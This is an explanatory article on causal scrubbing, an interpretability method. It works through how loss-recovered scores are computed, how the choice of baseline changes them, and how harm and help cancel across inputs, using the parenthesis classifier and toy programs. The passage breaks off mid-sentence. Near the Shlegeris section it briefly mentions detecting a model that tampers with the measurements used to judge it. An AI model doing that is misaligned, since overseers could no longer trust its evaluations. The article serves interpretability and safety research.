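# Cancelling errors in causal scrubbing's loss-recovered score, and how other measures of explanation compare

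## How causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a neural network

Causal scrubbing is a method for testing explanations of how a neural network produces its behaviour. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, introduced it in the 2022 post *Causal Scrubbing*. A researcher first writes down which parts of the network carry which information. The test then replaces the network's internal values with values from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference, and measures how well the network still performs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives a simple example. If part of a network detects whether the input is even, its value on one even input should work just as well for any other even input.

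A computational graph shows the arithmetic steps by which a network turns an input into an output. Each node is a computation, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second uses the first one's result. A node's activation is the result it produces on a particular input. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, typical nodes are attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and multilayer perceptrons, which transform the information at each position.

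*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone with access to a model can account for its behaviour in terms of weights and activations, but that this doesn't give a person any grasp of the principles at work. A mechanistic explanation tries to supply those principles by claiming that particular parts of the network carry out particular steps of a simpler procedure that a person can follow.

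Such claims are hard to evaluate. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers use incompatible metrics, often report carefully selected examples, and pay more attention to whether an explanation is understandable than to whether it is faithful to the network. Redwood Research made a similar complaint in 2022, saying that to judge a result, a reader had to understand both the explanation and the behaviour in depth and then trust their own judgement. The team wanted a method closer to automated software testing, one that a researcher could rerun after every change to a hypothesis.

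At the time, researchers usually tested explanations by ablation, which means disabling a component and seeing whether performance suffers. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer draft by the same team, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues note that ablations suit claims about which components matter, but not claims about what information each one processes. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later commented under Redwood Research's post that causal scrubbing's core contribution was a single number for a whole explanation. He doubted that anything simpler than making all the replacements at once could produce such a number.

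### The hypothesis as a pair of graphs

Causal scrubbing always explains the mean of some computable quantity $f(x)$ over the items $x$ in a dataset. Usually $x$ contains an input and its correct label, and $f$ runs the network on the input and returns the loss, a measure of how badly the output fits the label. The graph therefore includes the loss calculation as well as the network.

A hypothesis is a triple $h = (G, I, c)$:

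- $G$ is a computational graph that computes $f$. It must give the same value as $f$ on every item in the dataset, but the researcher may otherwise redraw it freely, splitting a sum into its terms or lumping many computations into one node. For a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, Redwood Research drew a graph with only five computations.
- $I$ is the interpretation, a graph whose nodes compute features that a person can usually name.
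- $c$ is the correspondence, which assigns each node of $I$ to a node of $G$. No two nodes of $I$ may share a partner, and every arrow in $I$ needs a matching arrow in $G$. Input goes to input and output to output.

The important nodes of $G$ are those with a partner in $I$. If the hypothesis is true, the other nodes should be irrelevant to the behaviour.

The correspondence doesn't specify how activation values map to feature values. A researcher can pair a node with the feature "the first number exceeds 3" without knowing which activation values indicate that it is true. The test doesn't need this mapping because it uses the feature only to sort inputs into groups, and checks whether inputs in the same group are interchangeable at that node. Interchangeability is a weaker claim than the one the researcher has in mind, which is that the activation represents the feature.

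### One run of the algorithm

In Redwood Research's small example, each item consists of three numbers $z_1, z_2, z_3$ and a label, True or False. Three nodes, A, B and C, read the numbers. A fourth node, D, combines their results, and a fifth computes the loss of D's output against the label. Under the hypothesis, A checks whether $z_1 > 3$, B checks whether $z_2 > 3$, and D takes the OR of the two, which is true if at least one check succeeds. Node C and $z_3$ have no role in the hypothesis.

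The algorithm starts at the output and works back to the inputs. In the run below, the first two items come from Redwood Research and the remaining numbers are invented.

1. Draw a reference item at random, say (5, 6, 7, True). Its label stays in place until the end.
2. Turn to D. The OR is true for the reference item, so draw another item for which it is true, say (8, 0, 4). D should now receive activations that fit this new item.
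3. Turn to the nodes that feed D. For A, 8 exceeds 3, so draw any item whose first number exceeds 3, say (9, 2, 1). For B, 0 does not exceed 3, so draw any item whose second number is 3 or less, say (1, 3, 6). C is unimportant, so draw any item at all and take C's activation on it.
4. Turn to the numbers that feed A and B. Only the first number should matter to A, so keep the 9 and fill the other two places from a random item; A might then run on (9, 7, 0). B keeps its 3 and gets random values in the first and third places, perhaps (6, 3, 8).
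5. Compute D from these activations of A, B and C, and then the loss against the label True.

By the end, only the label remains from the reference item. Both numbers in that item exceeded 3, whereas in the scrubbed run A's check should come out true and B's false. The OR is true either way, so if the hypothesis is right, D's output should be about as good as before.

Repeating this for many reference items and averaging gives the scrubbed loss. The hypothesis passes if this loss is close to the original model's. Redwood Research reports the comparison as "loss recovered", a scale on which the original model scores 100% and a model with shuffled outputs scores 0%.

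When a node has several unimportant parents, causal scrubbing takes all of their activations from a single random item. Redwood Research chose this rule because the score would otherwise depend on how the researcher drew the graph. An attention layer drawn as one node would get one random item, while the same layer drawn as twelve heads would get twelve.

A more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements, often several layers deep, and so has more ways to fail the test. On the parenthesis checker, a hypothesis that included an account of how two attention heads get their information recovered 88% of the loss. When the team added an account of a third head, the figure fell to 72%. Testing that final hypothesis combined up to 51 different inputs in a single run of the model.

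### Unfolding the graph into a tree

A real network feeds the same input to all of its parts, but in the run above A, B and C each received a different one. To allow this, causal scrubbing unfolds $G$ into a tree, where every path from the input to the output gets its own copy of the input and a node that feeds two others appears twice. In this tree, replacing an activation is the same as changing the copies of the input upstream of it.

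Unfolding the graph into a tree also allows a stricter test. Suppose a node P feeds the output both directly and through another node, Q. A researcher might believe that the direct route carries one feature of P and the route through Q carries another. In the ordinary graph, both routes use the same activation of P in each run. The tree has a separate copy of P for each route, so each copy can run on a different input, chosen to preserve only the feature that its route is supposed to carry.

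Chan and colleagues describe the outcome in terms of entropy, a measure of how random a distribution is. Causal scrubbing assigns items to the tree's copies of the input as randomly as possible, while ensuring that each node of $I$ receives the same combinations of values, with the same frequencies, as it would from unmixed items.

In practice, the program follows one path at a time instead of building the whole tree, so it visits a node once for every path from that node to the output. When a reader asked whether this would be slow for densely connected interpretations, a reply under Redwood Research's post confirmed that the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

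### Why resample?

A researcher tests whether a component is irrelevant by replacing its activation. Zero ablation replaces it with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with the component's average activation over the dataset. Causal scrubbing uses resampling ablation, which replaces it with the component's activation on another input drawn from the dataset.

Redwood Research bases its case for resampling on a definition of "irrelevant": the network may rely on the activation having its usual range and spread, but not on how it varies with the particular input. If "irrelevant" meant that the network didn't use the activation at all, replacing it with an enormous number should do no harm, but in real networks that would wreck the output. Resampling fits the weaker definition because, over many draws, the activation keeps its usual distribution and loses only its connection to the input.

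Zero and mean ablation change more than that. Zero is an arbitrary value for the network, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) acknowledges even though its main experiments use zero ablation. The mean may also be a value that the component never produces, and the network's response to it can then distort the measurement in either direction. Suppose a model predicts a quantity, and setting one irrelevant component to its mean happens to raise the prediction. Mean ablation then makes the component look useful on examples where the prediction was already too high and harmful on examples where it was too low. Both methods also remove the component's variation, which other parts of the network may depend on.

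Resampling removes information about the current input, but it can also insert false information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. Spoofing makes the network treat the input as a different one or gives it contradictory signals. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component with the constant that adds the least loss. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using a task in which the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. For the median component, their constant added only 17.7% as much loss as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation, so resampling caused more spoofing than mean ablation on this task.

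How much spoofing matters depends on the purpose. Li and Janson want to measure how much a component contributes, and spoofing distorts that measurement. A researcher who calls a component irrelevant makes a stronger claim, that nothing downstream uses its information. If that is true, false information should do no more harm than missing information. The objection has more force against the scores of hypotheses that are nearly right. Their scrubbed loss includes damage from misleading values as well as missing ones, so a low score can exaggerate how much the explanation left out.

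Replacements also differ in how much information they remove. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied models that judge statements true or false, and placed ablations of a component on one scale. The component's normal activation is at +1, an activation with no true-or-false signal is at 0, and one with the opposite signal is at −1. A resampled activation should fall wherever its donor input lies on this scale. A donor with the same answer would then change little, while one with the opposite answer could reverse the signal, so the effect of a single draw depends heavily on chance.

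Resampling ablation is a special case of an interchange intervention. In an interchange intervention, a model runs on a base input while some of its internal values are fixed to the values they have on other inputs, called source inputs. The measures that compete with causal scrubbing also use interchange interventions, and *Causal Abstraction* describes causal scrubbing as a recursive series of them on every connection in the network.

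### What a pass establishes

When a hypothesis passes, the test has confirmed one prediction, that making all the permitted replacements together leaves the average loss on this dataset roughly unchanged. Several kinds of uninformative or false hypotheses can also pass.

The easiest way to pass is to let $I$ be an exact copy of $G$, with each node paired with itself. Two items are then interchangeable at a node only if they produce the same activation there, so no replacement changes anything, and the hypothesis passes perfectly without simplifying the network. A shortage of data can have a similar effect. Redwood Research give the example of a passage with a particular first name at token positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at positions 13, 46 and 234. Web text probably contains only one such passage, so it can be replaced only with itself.

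A hypothesis can also name the wrong feature. If every French passage and no other passage in a dataset contains accented letters, then "this node detects French" and "this node detects accents" sort the dataset into the same two groups and permit the same swaps. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses a related case in which a node computes $1/x_0$ for a positive number $x_0$, but the interpretation gives the node's output as $x_0$. Any two inputs that agree on $x_0$ also agree on $1/x_0$, so the swaps have no effect, and causal scrubbing gives this interpretation the same perfect score as a correct one.

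Redwood Research also describe cases in which a hypothesis passes because it leaves out parts of the network that hurt performance. They regard a pass as defeasible, meaning that later arguments can overturn it. For example, making the hypothesis more specific can make the scrubbed loss worse.

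## What the loss-recovered percentage measures

A scrubbed loss of 0.52 means little on its own. It would be remarkably low for a model that predicts web text, and high for one that solves a simple task almost perfectly. The loss-recovered scale that Redwood Research uses therefore compares it with the original model's loss and with the randomized loss, which is the loss when the model's outputs are shuffled among the inputs:

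$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{randomized}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{randomized}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

The numerator is the scrubbed model's advantage over shuffled outputs, and the denominator is the original model's advantage over them.

Each end of the scale corresponds to a trivial hypothesis. A hypothesis that claims only that the network's output depends on the correct label scores 100%, because the test may swap outputs between inputs with the same label, which leaves the average loss unchanged. If a hypothesis claims no connection between inputs and outputs, the test may pair any output with any input, and the score is 0%. Redwood Research chose this second hypothesis as the zero point because the team wanted to explain why the model makes its guesses, and this is the best hypothesis that someone with no idea why could propose.

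The score can fall outside this range. Suppose a model has an original loss of 2.0 and a randomized loss of 6.0. If the replacements disable something that was hurting the model's predictions, the loss might drop to 1.8, for a score of 105%. If they make the model confidently wrong, the loss might rise to 6.4, for a score of −10%. Redwood Research warns that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction" and describes it as an arithmetic aid for comparing losses. A score of 80% doesn't mean the hypothesis accounts for 80% of the mechanism. The formula also uses only averages, so lower loss on some inputs can offset higher loss on others, as *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* demonstrates.

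### Scoring the parenthesis classifier

Redwood Research's parenthesis checker is a transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer. It classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, where balanced means that every opening parenthesis has a matching closing one. In these experiments, 26% of the strings are balanced. The model is almost never wrong, and its loss is 0.0003 (experiment 0a).

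Shuffling the model's outputs raises the loss to 4.30 and cuts the accuracy to 61% (experiment 0b). The accuracy is about what one would expect, because a random string's output matches the label whenever both strings are balanced or both are unbalanced, which happens with probability $0.26^2 + 0.74^2 \approx 0.62$. The loss is high because the model is so confident. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. Only 39% of the outputs are wrong, so their loss must average about 11 to bring the overall average to 4.30. A loss of 11 corresponds to giving the correct label a probability below 1 in 50,000.

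According to the team's explanation, the model applies two tests:

- The equal count test checks whether the string has as many opening as closing parentheses.
- The horizon test reads from right to left and checks that the opening parentheses never outnumber the closing ones.

Experiment 1a assigns these tests to three attention heads. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 (the digits give the layer and the head) tell the output whether the string passes the equal count test, and head 2.1 does the same for the horizon test. The hypothesis treats everything else that feeds the output directly as irrelevant. Over 2,000 scrubbed runs the average loss was 0.52, so

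$$\frac{4.30 - 0.52}{4.30 - 0.0003} = \frac{3.78}{4.2997} \approx 88\%.$$

Experiment 1b changes the feature assigned to heads 1.0 and 2.0, and its loss of 0.30 gives a score of 93%. Experiment 4, the detailed hypothesis mentioned earlier, scored 72%. It combines two experiments with losses of 0.53 and 0.68, and its own loss of 1.22 is close to their sum, so small inaccuracies in separate parts of the explanation added up.

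A loss can't be negative, so no hypothesis about this model could score above 100.007%. Hypotheses can score well above 100% only when the original model has a substantial loss.

### Replacing the zero point with a constant guess

A program that never looks at the string could give every string a 26% chance of being balanced. Its loss would be

$$-(0.26 \ln 0.26 + 0.74 \ln 0.74) \approx 0.573.$$

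This is less than half the loss of experiment 4. In a comment under the results, one of the authors pointed out that the team's final hypothesis did worse than a constant model and acknowledged that the post should have included the comparison.

The formula can also use the constant guess as its zero point, with 0.573 replacing 4.30. The last column below shows the results. These results and the two scores for the constant guess are recalculations from Redwood Research's losses, not figures it published.

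| Model or hypothesis | Loss | Accuracy | Score with shuffled outputs at 0% | Score with constant guess at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (0a) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Experiment 1b | 0.30 | 91% | 93% | 48% |
| Experiment 1a | 0.52 | 88% | 88% | 9% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 74% | 87% | 0% |
| Experiment 4 | 1.22 | 82% | 72% | −113% |
| Shuffled outputs (0b) | 4.30 | 61% | 0% | −651% |

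Hypotheses keep the same order on both scales, but the distances between them change. Each point below 100% on Redwood Research's scale becomes about 7.5 points on the other. Any hypothesis that scores below about 87% on Redwood's scale has a higher loss than a constant guess that ignores the input. Experiment 1a scores barely above that threshold. Its loss is only 0.053 lower than the constant guess's, and the standard error of its loss is 0.04, so the data don't firmly establish that it does better.

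The author who raised the problem still considered the results meaningful. Resampling preserves the variation in the network's activations, so the scrubbed model stays about as confident as the original and incurs a large loss when it is wrong. A constant guess avoids this penalty because it is never confident. The accuracies support the argument, since experiment 4 gets 82% of strings right and the constant guess, which amounts to always answering "unbalanced", gets 74%.

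The author also predicted that the scrubbed model would do much better than a constant after a simple correction, which rescales and shifts its log probabilities to fit the labels and mainly reduces its confidence. The comment reports no test of this, but we can estimate the effect roughly by assuming that the scrubbed model's outputs are nearly all-or-nothing and that the 18% of strings it gets wrong are all balanced ones it calls unbalanced. Its "balanced" answers are then always right. It answers "unbalanced" 92% of the time, and about a fifth of those strings are balanced, so the corrected model would give every string it calls unbalanced about a 20% probability of being balanced. This would lower the loss from 1.22 to about 0.45 and raise the score, on the scale that starts at the constant guess, from −113% to about 21%. Under these assumptions, the detailed hypothesis preserves some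 information about which strings are balanced, but much less than a reader would infer from "72%".

Tao Lin, whom Redwood Research lists among the post's authors, was not persuaded. He didn't object in principle to evaluations in which a model does worse than a rock, but he thought the team shouldn't expect anyone else to care about such numbers "without very extensive justification".

Shuffled outputs are the natural baseline for explaining the model's own guesses, including their confidence, because resampling whole outputs can't make a confident network cautious. The constant guess is the baseline for testing whether the scrubbed model's probabilities are useful for the task. A percentage reported without the underlying losses hides this difference. On the parenthesis task, the choice of baseline determines whether experiment 4 looks mostly successful or worse than the constant guess.

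### A slightly wrong feature can score 88%

Experiments 1a and 1b differ only in what heads 1.0 and 2.0 are supposed to detect. In 1a the feature is the equal count test. In 1b it is a stricter test that also requires the first parenthesis to be an opening one, so `)(()` passes the first test but fails the second.

Under the hypothesis in 1a, a balanced string may therefore receive these heads' activations from `)(()`. But the team's earlier plots had shown that head 2.0 treats strings of this kind as unbalanced, and that head 1.0 behaves similarly, so the swap inserts evidence against the correct answer. In experiment 1b, which excludes this swap, the average loss fell from 1.31 to 0.65 on balanced strings and from 0.25 to 0.18 on unbalanced strings.

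For comparison, the constant guess has a loss of 1.35 on balanced strings and 0.30 on unbalanced ones. With the wrong feature, the scrubbed model had almost the same loss as the constant guess in both groups, yet the hypothesis scored 88%. It scored well partly because the equal count test usually agrees with the stricter one, and partly because the randomized loss is much higher than 0.52.

Unlike French text and accented letters in the earlier example, the two features here sometimes occur separately in the data, and the score improved when Redwood Research corrected the mistake. But a score of 88% was little reason to suspect a mistake, and the team acknowledged that the result of 1a alone would not have made the need for an improvement clear.

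To find such mistakes, the team suggests running pairs of experiments that differ only in whether they scrub a particular component. For example, the earlier hypothesis about how two heads get their information, which also scored 88%, names head 0.0 as the source for heads 1.0 and 2.0. When the team replaced head 0.0's output along those routes with its output on a random string, the score fell only to 84%. Only this four-point drop is evidence that head 0.0 matters there. Even a difference between scores can mislead. Adding detail to experiment 3a raised the score in 3c and 3d for reasons that the team considered unjustified.

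### Comparing percentages across papers

Later work on circuits, the subsets of a network that supposedly carry out a task, uses similar fractions with other zero points. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 paper, compares a circuit's performance with that of the whole model, and sets zero at the performance of a model with every node fixed at its mean activation. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) sets zero at the result of a run on corrupted activations. It counts a circuit as faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the difference between the corrupted and normal runs, and reports values above 100% as overshoot. A threshold that is sensible for one zero point can be far too lenient for another. On the parenthesis scale, a threshold of 85% would allow losses of up to 0.645, which is worse than the constant guess.

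The replacement method also matters. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) used mean ablation and acknowledges that its circuits are not fully faithful by causal scrubbing's standards. Early experiments for the paper used activation patching, which inserts activations from another input. Good scores were much easier to get that way, but the circuits were less satisfying on inspection. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) cautions more generally that a circuit can score better because its computation happens to work well with the replacement values, even if it is no closer to the mechanism the network normally uses.

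### Shlegeris's doubts

A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris commented on Redwood Research's post that his biggest regret about the research was having thought he knew how to interpret its numbers. "I don't really know what those numbers mean", he wrote, crediting Lin among others for pressing the point. He was referring to scores of around 20% and 50%, which were lower than the post's main results, and he didn't say which baseline they used. If the scores had been something like 95%, he would have been inclined to call the explanations basically correct. At the lower scores he considered them partially correct, which left open how to measure partial correctness and how much of it would be enough. He found it plausible that the explanations were already good enough for AI safety work, but also that they were too incomplete to be of any use.

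He proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them. A good explanation might help a researcher construct inputs that make the model fail, or distinguish cases where the model reaches its answer by different mechanisms. Researchers could still search for explanations with high causal scrubbing scores, but they would judge the results by how much they helped with such tasks. He compared this to how developers train language models to predict text but evaluate them largely on whether they write plausible continuations.

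Comparing loss-recovered scores with results on practical tasks would give the percentage a meaning that it can't get from the formula alone. If explanations that score 90% regularly help researchers find failures and those that score 70% don't, the difference matters in practice, whichever baseline the researchers use. Showing this would require many explanations that have been both scored and tested on a practical task.

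In a later review, Shlegeris still considered causal scrubbing's metric by far the most reasonable. But he had come to doubt that anyone could produce very faithful, human-understandable explanations of models beyond toy examples, so he cared less about measuring faithfulness. He advised researchers who use a model's internals to test their techniques directly on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements people use to judge it.

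## How gains on some inputs hide losses on others

Suppose a model has an original loss of 2.0 and a randomized loss of 6.0, and two hypotheses about it both have a scrubbed loss of 2.2, so each scores 95%. Under the first hypothesis, the replacements raise the loss by 0.2 on every input. Under the second, they raise it by 1.2 on half of the inputs and lower it by 0.8 on the other half. The second set of replacements disturbs the model far more, but most of the effect is lost in the average because of cancellation across inputs. If the increases and decreases balance exactly, a false hypothesis scores 100%.

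### Harm and help

For an input $x$ and one draw $r$ of replacements, the change in loss is

$$d(x, r) = L_{\text{scrubbed}}(x, r) - L_{\text{original}}(x).$$

Both losses use the label of $x$. A positive change is harm and a negative one is help:

$$\text{harm} = \max(d, 0), \qquad \text{help} = \max(-d, 0).$$

On any one draw, at least one of the two is zero, and $d$ equals harm minus help. Averaged over inputs and draws, $d$ is the scrubbed loss minus the original loss, so the formula for loss recovered becomes

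$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean harm} - \text{mean help}}{L_{\text{randomized}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

The denominator is the same for every hypothesis about a given model and dataset, so the score depends only on mean harm minus mean help. This difference is 0.2 for both hypotheses in the opening example. The first has a mean harm of 0.2 and no help, and the second has a mean harm of 0.6 and a mean help of 0.4.

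The mean absolute change, the average of $|d|$, is the sum of mean harm and mean help rather than their difference. It is 0.2 for the first hypothesis and 1.0 for the second. If a researcher reports both the net change and the mean absolute change, readers can calculate mean harm as half the sum of the two numbers and mean help as half their difference.

Calculating the change in loss for each run takes little extra computation. Redwood Research's pseudocode already collects the result of every scrubbed run in a list, then returns only the list's mean. A researcher also needs the unmodified model's loss on the same reference items.

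*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a study of language models' medical reasoning, reports a similar pair of numbers separately. It blanks out one step of a model's written reasoning at a time and checks the answer. The damage rate is how often the answer is then wrong on questions the model originally got right, and the rescue rate is how often it is then right on questions the model originally got wrong. The study also reports damage minus rescue, but this difference isn't the change in accuracy, because the two rates cover different sets of questions. If a model gets 80% of questions right, a damage rate of 10% and a rescue rate of 40% leave its accuracy unchanged, since each affects 8% of all questions. Harm and help are both averages over the whole dataset, so they don't have this complication.

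### Take the absolute value before averaging

The mean absolute change prevents cancellation only if the absolute value is taken for each draw before averaging. Suppose the original loss on some input is 2, and two equally likely draws of replacements give losses of 0 and 4. The average loss over draws is 2, so averaging first shows no change on this input. Taking absolute values first turns the changes of −2 and +2 into a mean of 2. In general, averaging over draws first either lowers the result or leaves it the same.

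Researchers have averaged losses both before and after comparing them. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) tests claims that only certain paths through a network matter by feeding a different input to all the other paths. To score a claim by loss, it takes the absolute difference in loss for each pair of original and replacement inputs, then averages those differences. It also describes comparing the two average losses instead, and warns that increases and decreases in loss can then cancel, making the unexplained effect look too small.

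For a single input, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues average the signed change over many replacement inputs to see whether replacing a path helps or hurts overall. Taking absolute values would lose this information. But a signed average near zero can mean either that the path has no effect on that input or that it has large effects in opposite directions.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) define a component's contribution as the absolute value of its average effect over many pairs of prompts. Their fast, gradient-based estimate of this contribution takes the absolute value for each pair before averaging, because positive and negative estimates on different pairs could otherwise cancel and make an important component look negligible.

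### A control in which the score works

The clearest demonstrations of cancellation come from *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, which Jérémy Scheurer, David Lindner and three co-authors published in March 2023. They ran causal scrubbing on small hand-written programs instead of trained networks, so they knew what each program computed and which hypotheses were false.

The first experiment used a program that adds four digits from left to right, as $((x_0 + x_1) + x_2) + x_3$. Its answers are always correct, so its loss is 0. The experiment tested 24 hypotheses, one for each order in which a program could add the digits. Each hypothesis was scored over 10,000 resampled runs using mean squared error, the average squared difference between answer and label.

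A hypothesis that gets the order of the additions wrong leads to harmful swaps. Suppose it claims that the first addition combines $x_0$ and $x_2$, when the program adds $x_0$ and $x_1$. For the array [4, 9, 6, 1], $x_0 + x_2$ is 10, so the test may take the first addition's result from [3, 2, 7, 5], where $x_0 + x_2$ is also 10. That result is 5 instead of 13, so the total usually comes out wrong.

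The scores ranked the hypotheses sensibly. Exchanging $x_0$ and $x_1$ didn't change the loss, as expected, because the first partial sum stays the same. Other exchanges raised the loss, and hypotheses that got more of the additions wrong had higher losses. The team measured a randomized loss of 68.2, close to the 66 calculated for random pairs of arrays.

Cancellation was impossible in this experiment. The program makes no errors, so each replacement either leaves the loss unchanged or raises it. The net change in loss therefore equals the mean absolute change.

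A wrong explanation can also pass when no errors cancel. The team also tested a variant of the earlier example that confuses $1/x_0$ with $x_0$, and measured a scrubbed loss of 0. Scrubbing didn't change the loss on any input, so the mean absolute change is zero and misses the mistake, as the score does.

### XOR

In the first example of cancellation, the inputs are the four pairs of bits, all equally common. The correct label is their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The model instead returns the first bit. The hypothesis is that it returns the second bit.

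The test may therefore replace an input with any other input that has the same second bit. The model's output then depends on the first bit of the replacement, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The table shows the results, using the absolute difference between output and label as the loss.

| Input | Label | Model's output | Original loss | Scrubbed output | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
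| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or +1 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or −1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | +1 or 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | −1 or 0 |

Half of the draws do harm on the two inputs that the model gets right, and half of the draws help on the two that it gets wrong. Mean harm and mean help are both 0.25, so the expected scrubbed loss is 0.5, the same as the original. The team measured 0.51 and attributed the difference to sampling noise. The mean absolute change is 0.5 because the replacements change the output on half of all draws.

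*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes this result as 100% of the loss recovered. Strictly, the score is undefined. The randomized loss is also 0.5, so the formula gives

$$\frac{0.5 - 0.5}{0.5 - 0.5} = \frac{0}{0}.$$

The model does no better than random outputs on this task, so there is no performance for a hypothesis to recover. A hypothesis that nothing in the input matters would have the same scrubbed loss. The example shows that scrubbing with a false hypothesis can leave the average loss unchanged, but it doesn't show that a false hypothesis can earn a high score.

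Computing the score separately for each input does give an answer here, which is 0% for all four inputs. Each input's scrubbed loss averages 0.5, the same as with random outputs, while its original loss is 0 or 1.

### A sum that is always 2 too high

The team added a second example because the first model was no better than chance. Its inputs are arrays of digits from 0 to 9, except that the last entry is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The label is the sum of the array. The model outputs the sum plus 2, so its absolute error is always 2. Under the hypothesis, the last entry is irrelevant.

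This is false, since changing the last entry from −1 to +1 raises the model's output by 2. The array [4, 9, 6, 1] sums to 20, but the model outputs 22. If the test replaces the last entry with −1, the model outputs 20, which is correct for the original array because the replacement cancels the model's error. The array [4, 9, 6, −1] sums to 18, but the model outputs 20. Replacing the last entry with +1 raises the output to 22 and doubles the error from 2 to 4.

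The four combinations of original and inserted entry are equally likely:

| Original last entry | Inserted entry | Absolute error | Change from 2 | Squared error | Change from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| −1 | +1 | 4 | +2 | 16 | +12 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | | 2 | 0 | 6 | +2 |

With absolute error, a quarter of the draws have an error of 0, a quarter have an error of 4, and half stay at 2. The average is still 2.0, which is also what the team measured. The randomized loss was 6.0, so this time the score is well defined:

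$$\frac{6.0 - 2.0}{6.0 - 2.0} = 100\%.$$

Mean harm and mean help are both 0.5, and the mean absolute change is 1.0.

We can measure how much cancellation adds to the score by comparing this model with one that adds correctly, without the extra 2. Under the same false hypothesis, half of the draws leave the correct model's answer off by 2, so its loss rises from 0 to 1. Its randomized loss would be about 5.8, for a score of about 83%. The extra 2 therefore raises the score by about 17 points, even though the hypothesis is equally false for both models. The mean absolute change is 1.0 for both.

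The absolute value must be taken before averaging over draws. The example can be extended to show this by making the last entry −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability. On an array that ends in 0, the inserted entry changes the error by −1, 0 or +1, and these changes average to zero. Averaging over draws first would miss the effect on such arrays and give 0.67 for the whole dataset. Taking the absolute value of each draw's change first gives a mean of 0.89.

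### The same example with squared error

Squared error penalizes large mistakes more heavily, so the gains no longer make up for the losses. In the last columns of the table, an error of 4 gives a loss of 16, and the average loss rises from 4 to 6, with a mean harm of 3 and a mean help of 1.

The score nevertheless stays high. For an array with four entries, three digits and the final −1 or +1, the randomized loss follows from the variance of the sum. A digit from 0 to 9 has a variance of 8.25 and the last entry has a variance of 1, so the sum has a variance of $3 \times 8.25 + 1 = 25.75$. The difference between two independent sums has twice that variance, 51.5, and the extra 2 adds $2^2 = 4$ to the expected squared error, for a total of 55.5. The score is then

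$$\frac{55.5 - 6}{55.5 - 4} = \frac{49.5}{51.5} \approx 96\%.$$

The hypothesis gets this high score because the last entry accounts for only about 4% of the variance of the sum. With ten digits instead of three, the score would be almost 99%. Cancellation isn't the reason, because without the extra 2 the original loss would be 0, the scrubbed loss 2 and the randomized loss 51.5, which gives the same score. A researcher who switched to squared error to avoid cancellation would see the loss rise by half, from 4 to 6, but could easily miss the problem if the report gave only the percentage.

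### Choosing the worst replacements

Another remedy discussed in the post's comments is to judge a hypothesis by the permitted replacements that make it look worst. One of the post's authors expected this to avoid the cancellation in both examples, but thought it might be less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is.

Whether a worst-case test reveals the hidden losses depends on how freely it can choose replacements. If it must use one fixed replacement for all the inputs that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable, it works in the offset example, where always inserting +1 raises the average absolute error to 3 and lowers the score to 75%. It fails in the XOR example, because a fixed replacement makes the model's output depend only on the second input bit. That output matches the XOR half of the time, so the loss stays at 0.5 whichever replacement the test uses. If the test can choose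 the worst replacement separately for each input, the XOR loss rises to 1.0.

### How much cancellation the original loss allows

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* observes that cancellation mainly occurs when the model's own loss is substantial, because a model that makes errors leaves room for improvement. A simple inequality makes this precise for any non-negative loss.

On a single input, replacements can at best lower the loss to zero, so the help on that input is at most its original loss. Averaging over inputs and draws gives

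$$\text{mean help} \le L_{\text{original}}.$$

The mean absolute change is mean harm plus mean help, which equals the net change plus twice the mean help. Therefore

$$\text{mean absolute change} \le (L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{original}}) + 2L_{\text{original}}.$$

The two sides are equal if the replacements remove every error the model made and increase the loss only on inputs where it was zero.

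Almost no cancellation is possible for the parenthesis classifier, because its original loss is 0.0003 and loss can't fall below zero. In experiment 1a, the scrubbed loss is 0.52, so the mean absolute change must lie between 0.5197 and 0.5203, and almost all of it comes from inputs where the loss rose. Cancellation therefore can't explain why the slightly wrong feature in that experiment scored 88%.

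In the offset example, the mean absolute change is well below its upper limit. With absolute error, the net change is 0 and the original loss is 2, so the limit is $0 + 2 \times 2 = 4$, and the actual value is 1.0. With squared error, the limit is $2 + 2 \times 4 = 10$, and the actual value is 4.

The inequality also gives a quick check on a published score. When a hypothesis scores 100%, mean harm equals mean help, so the hidden harm is at most the original loss. In percentage points, this is

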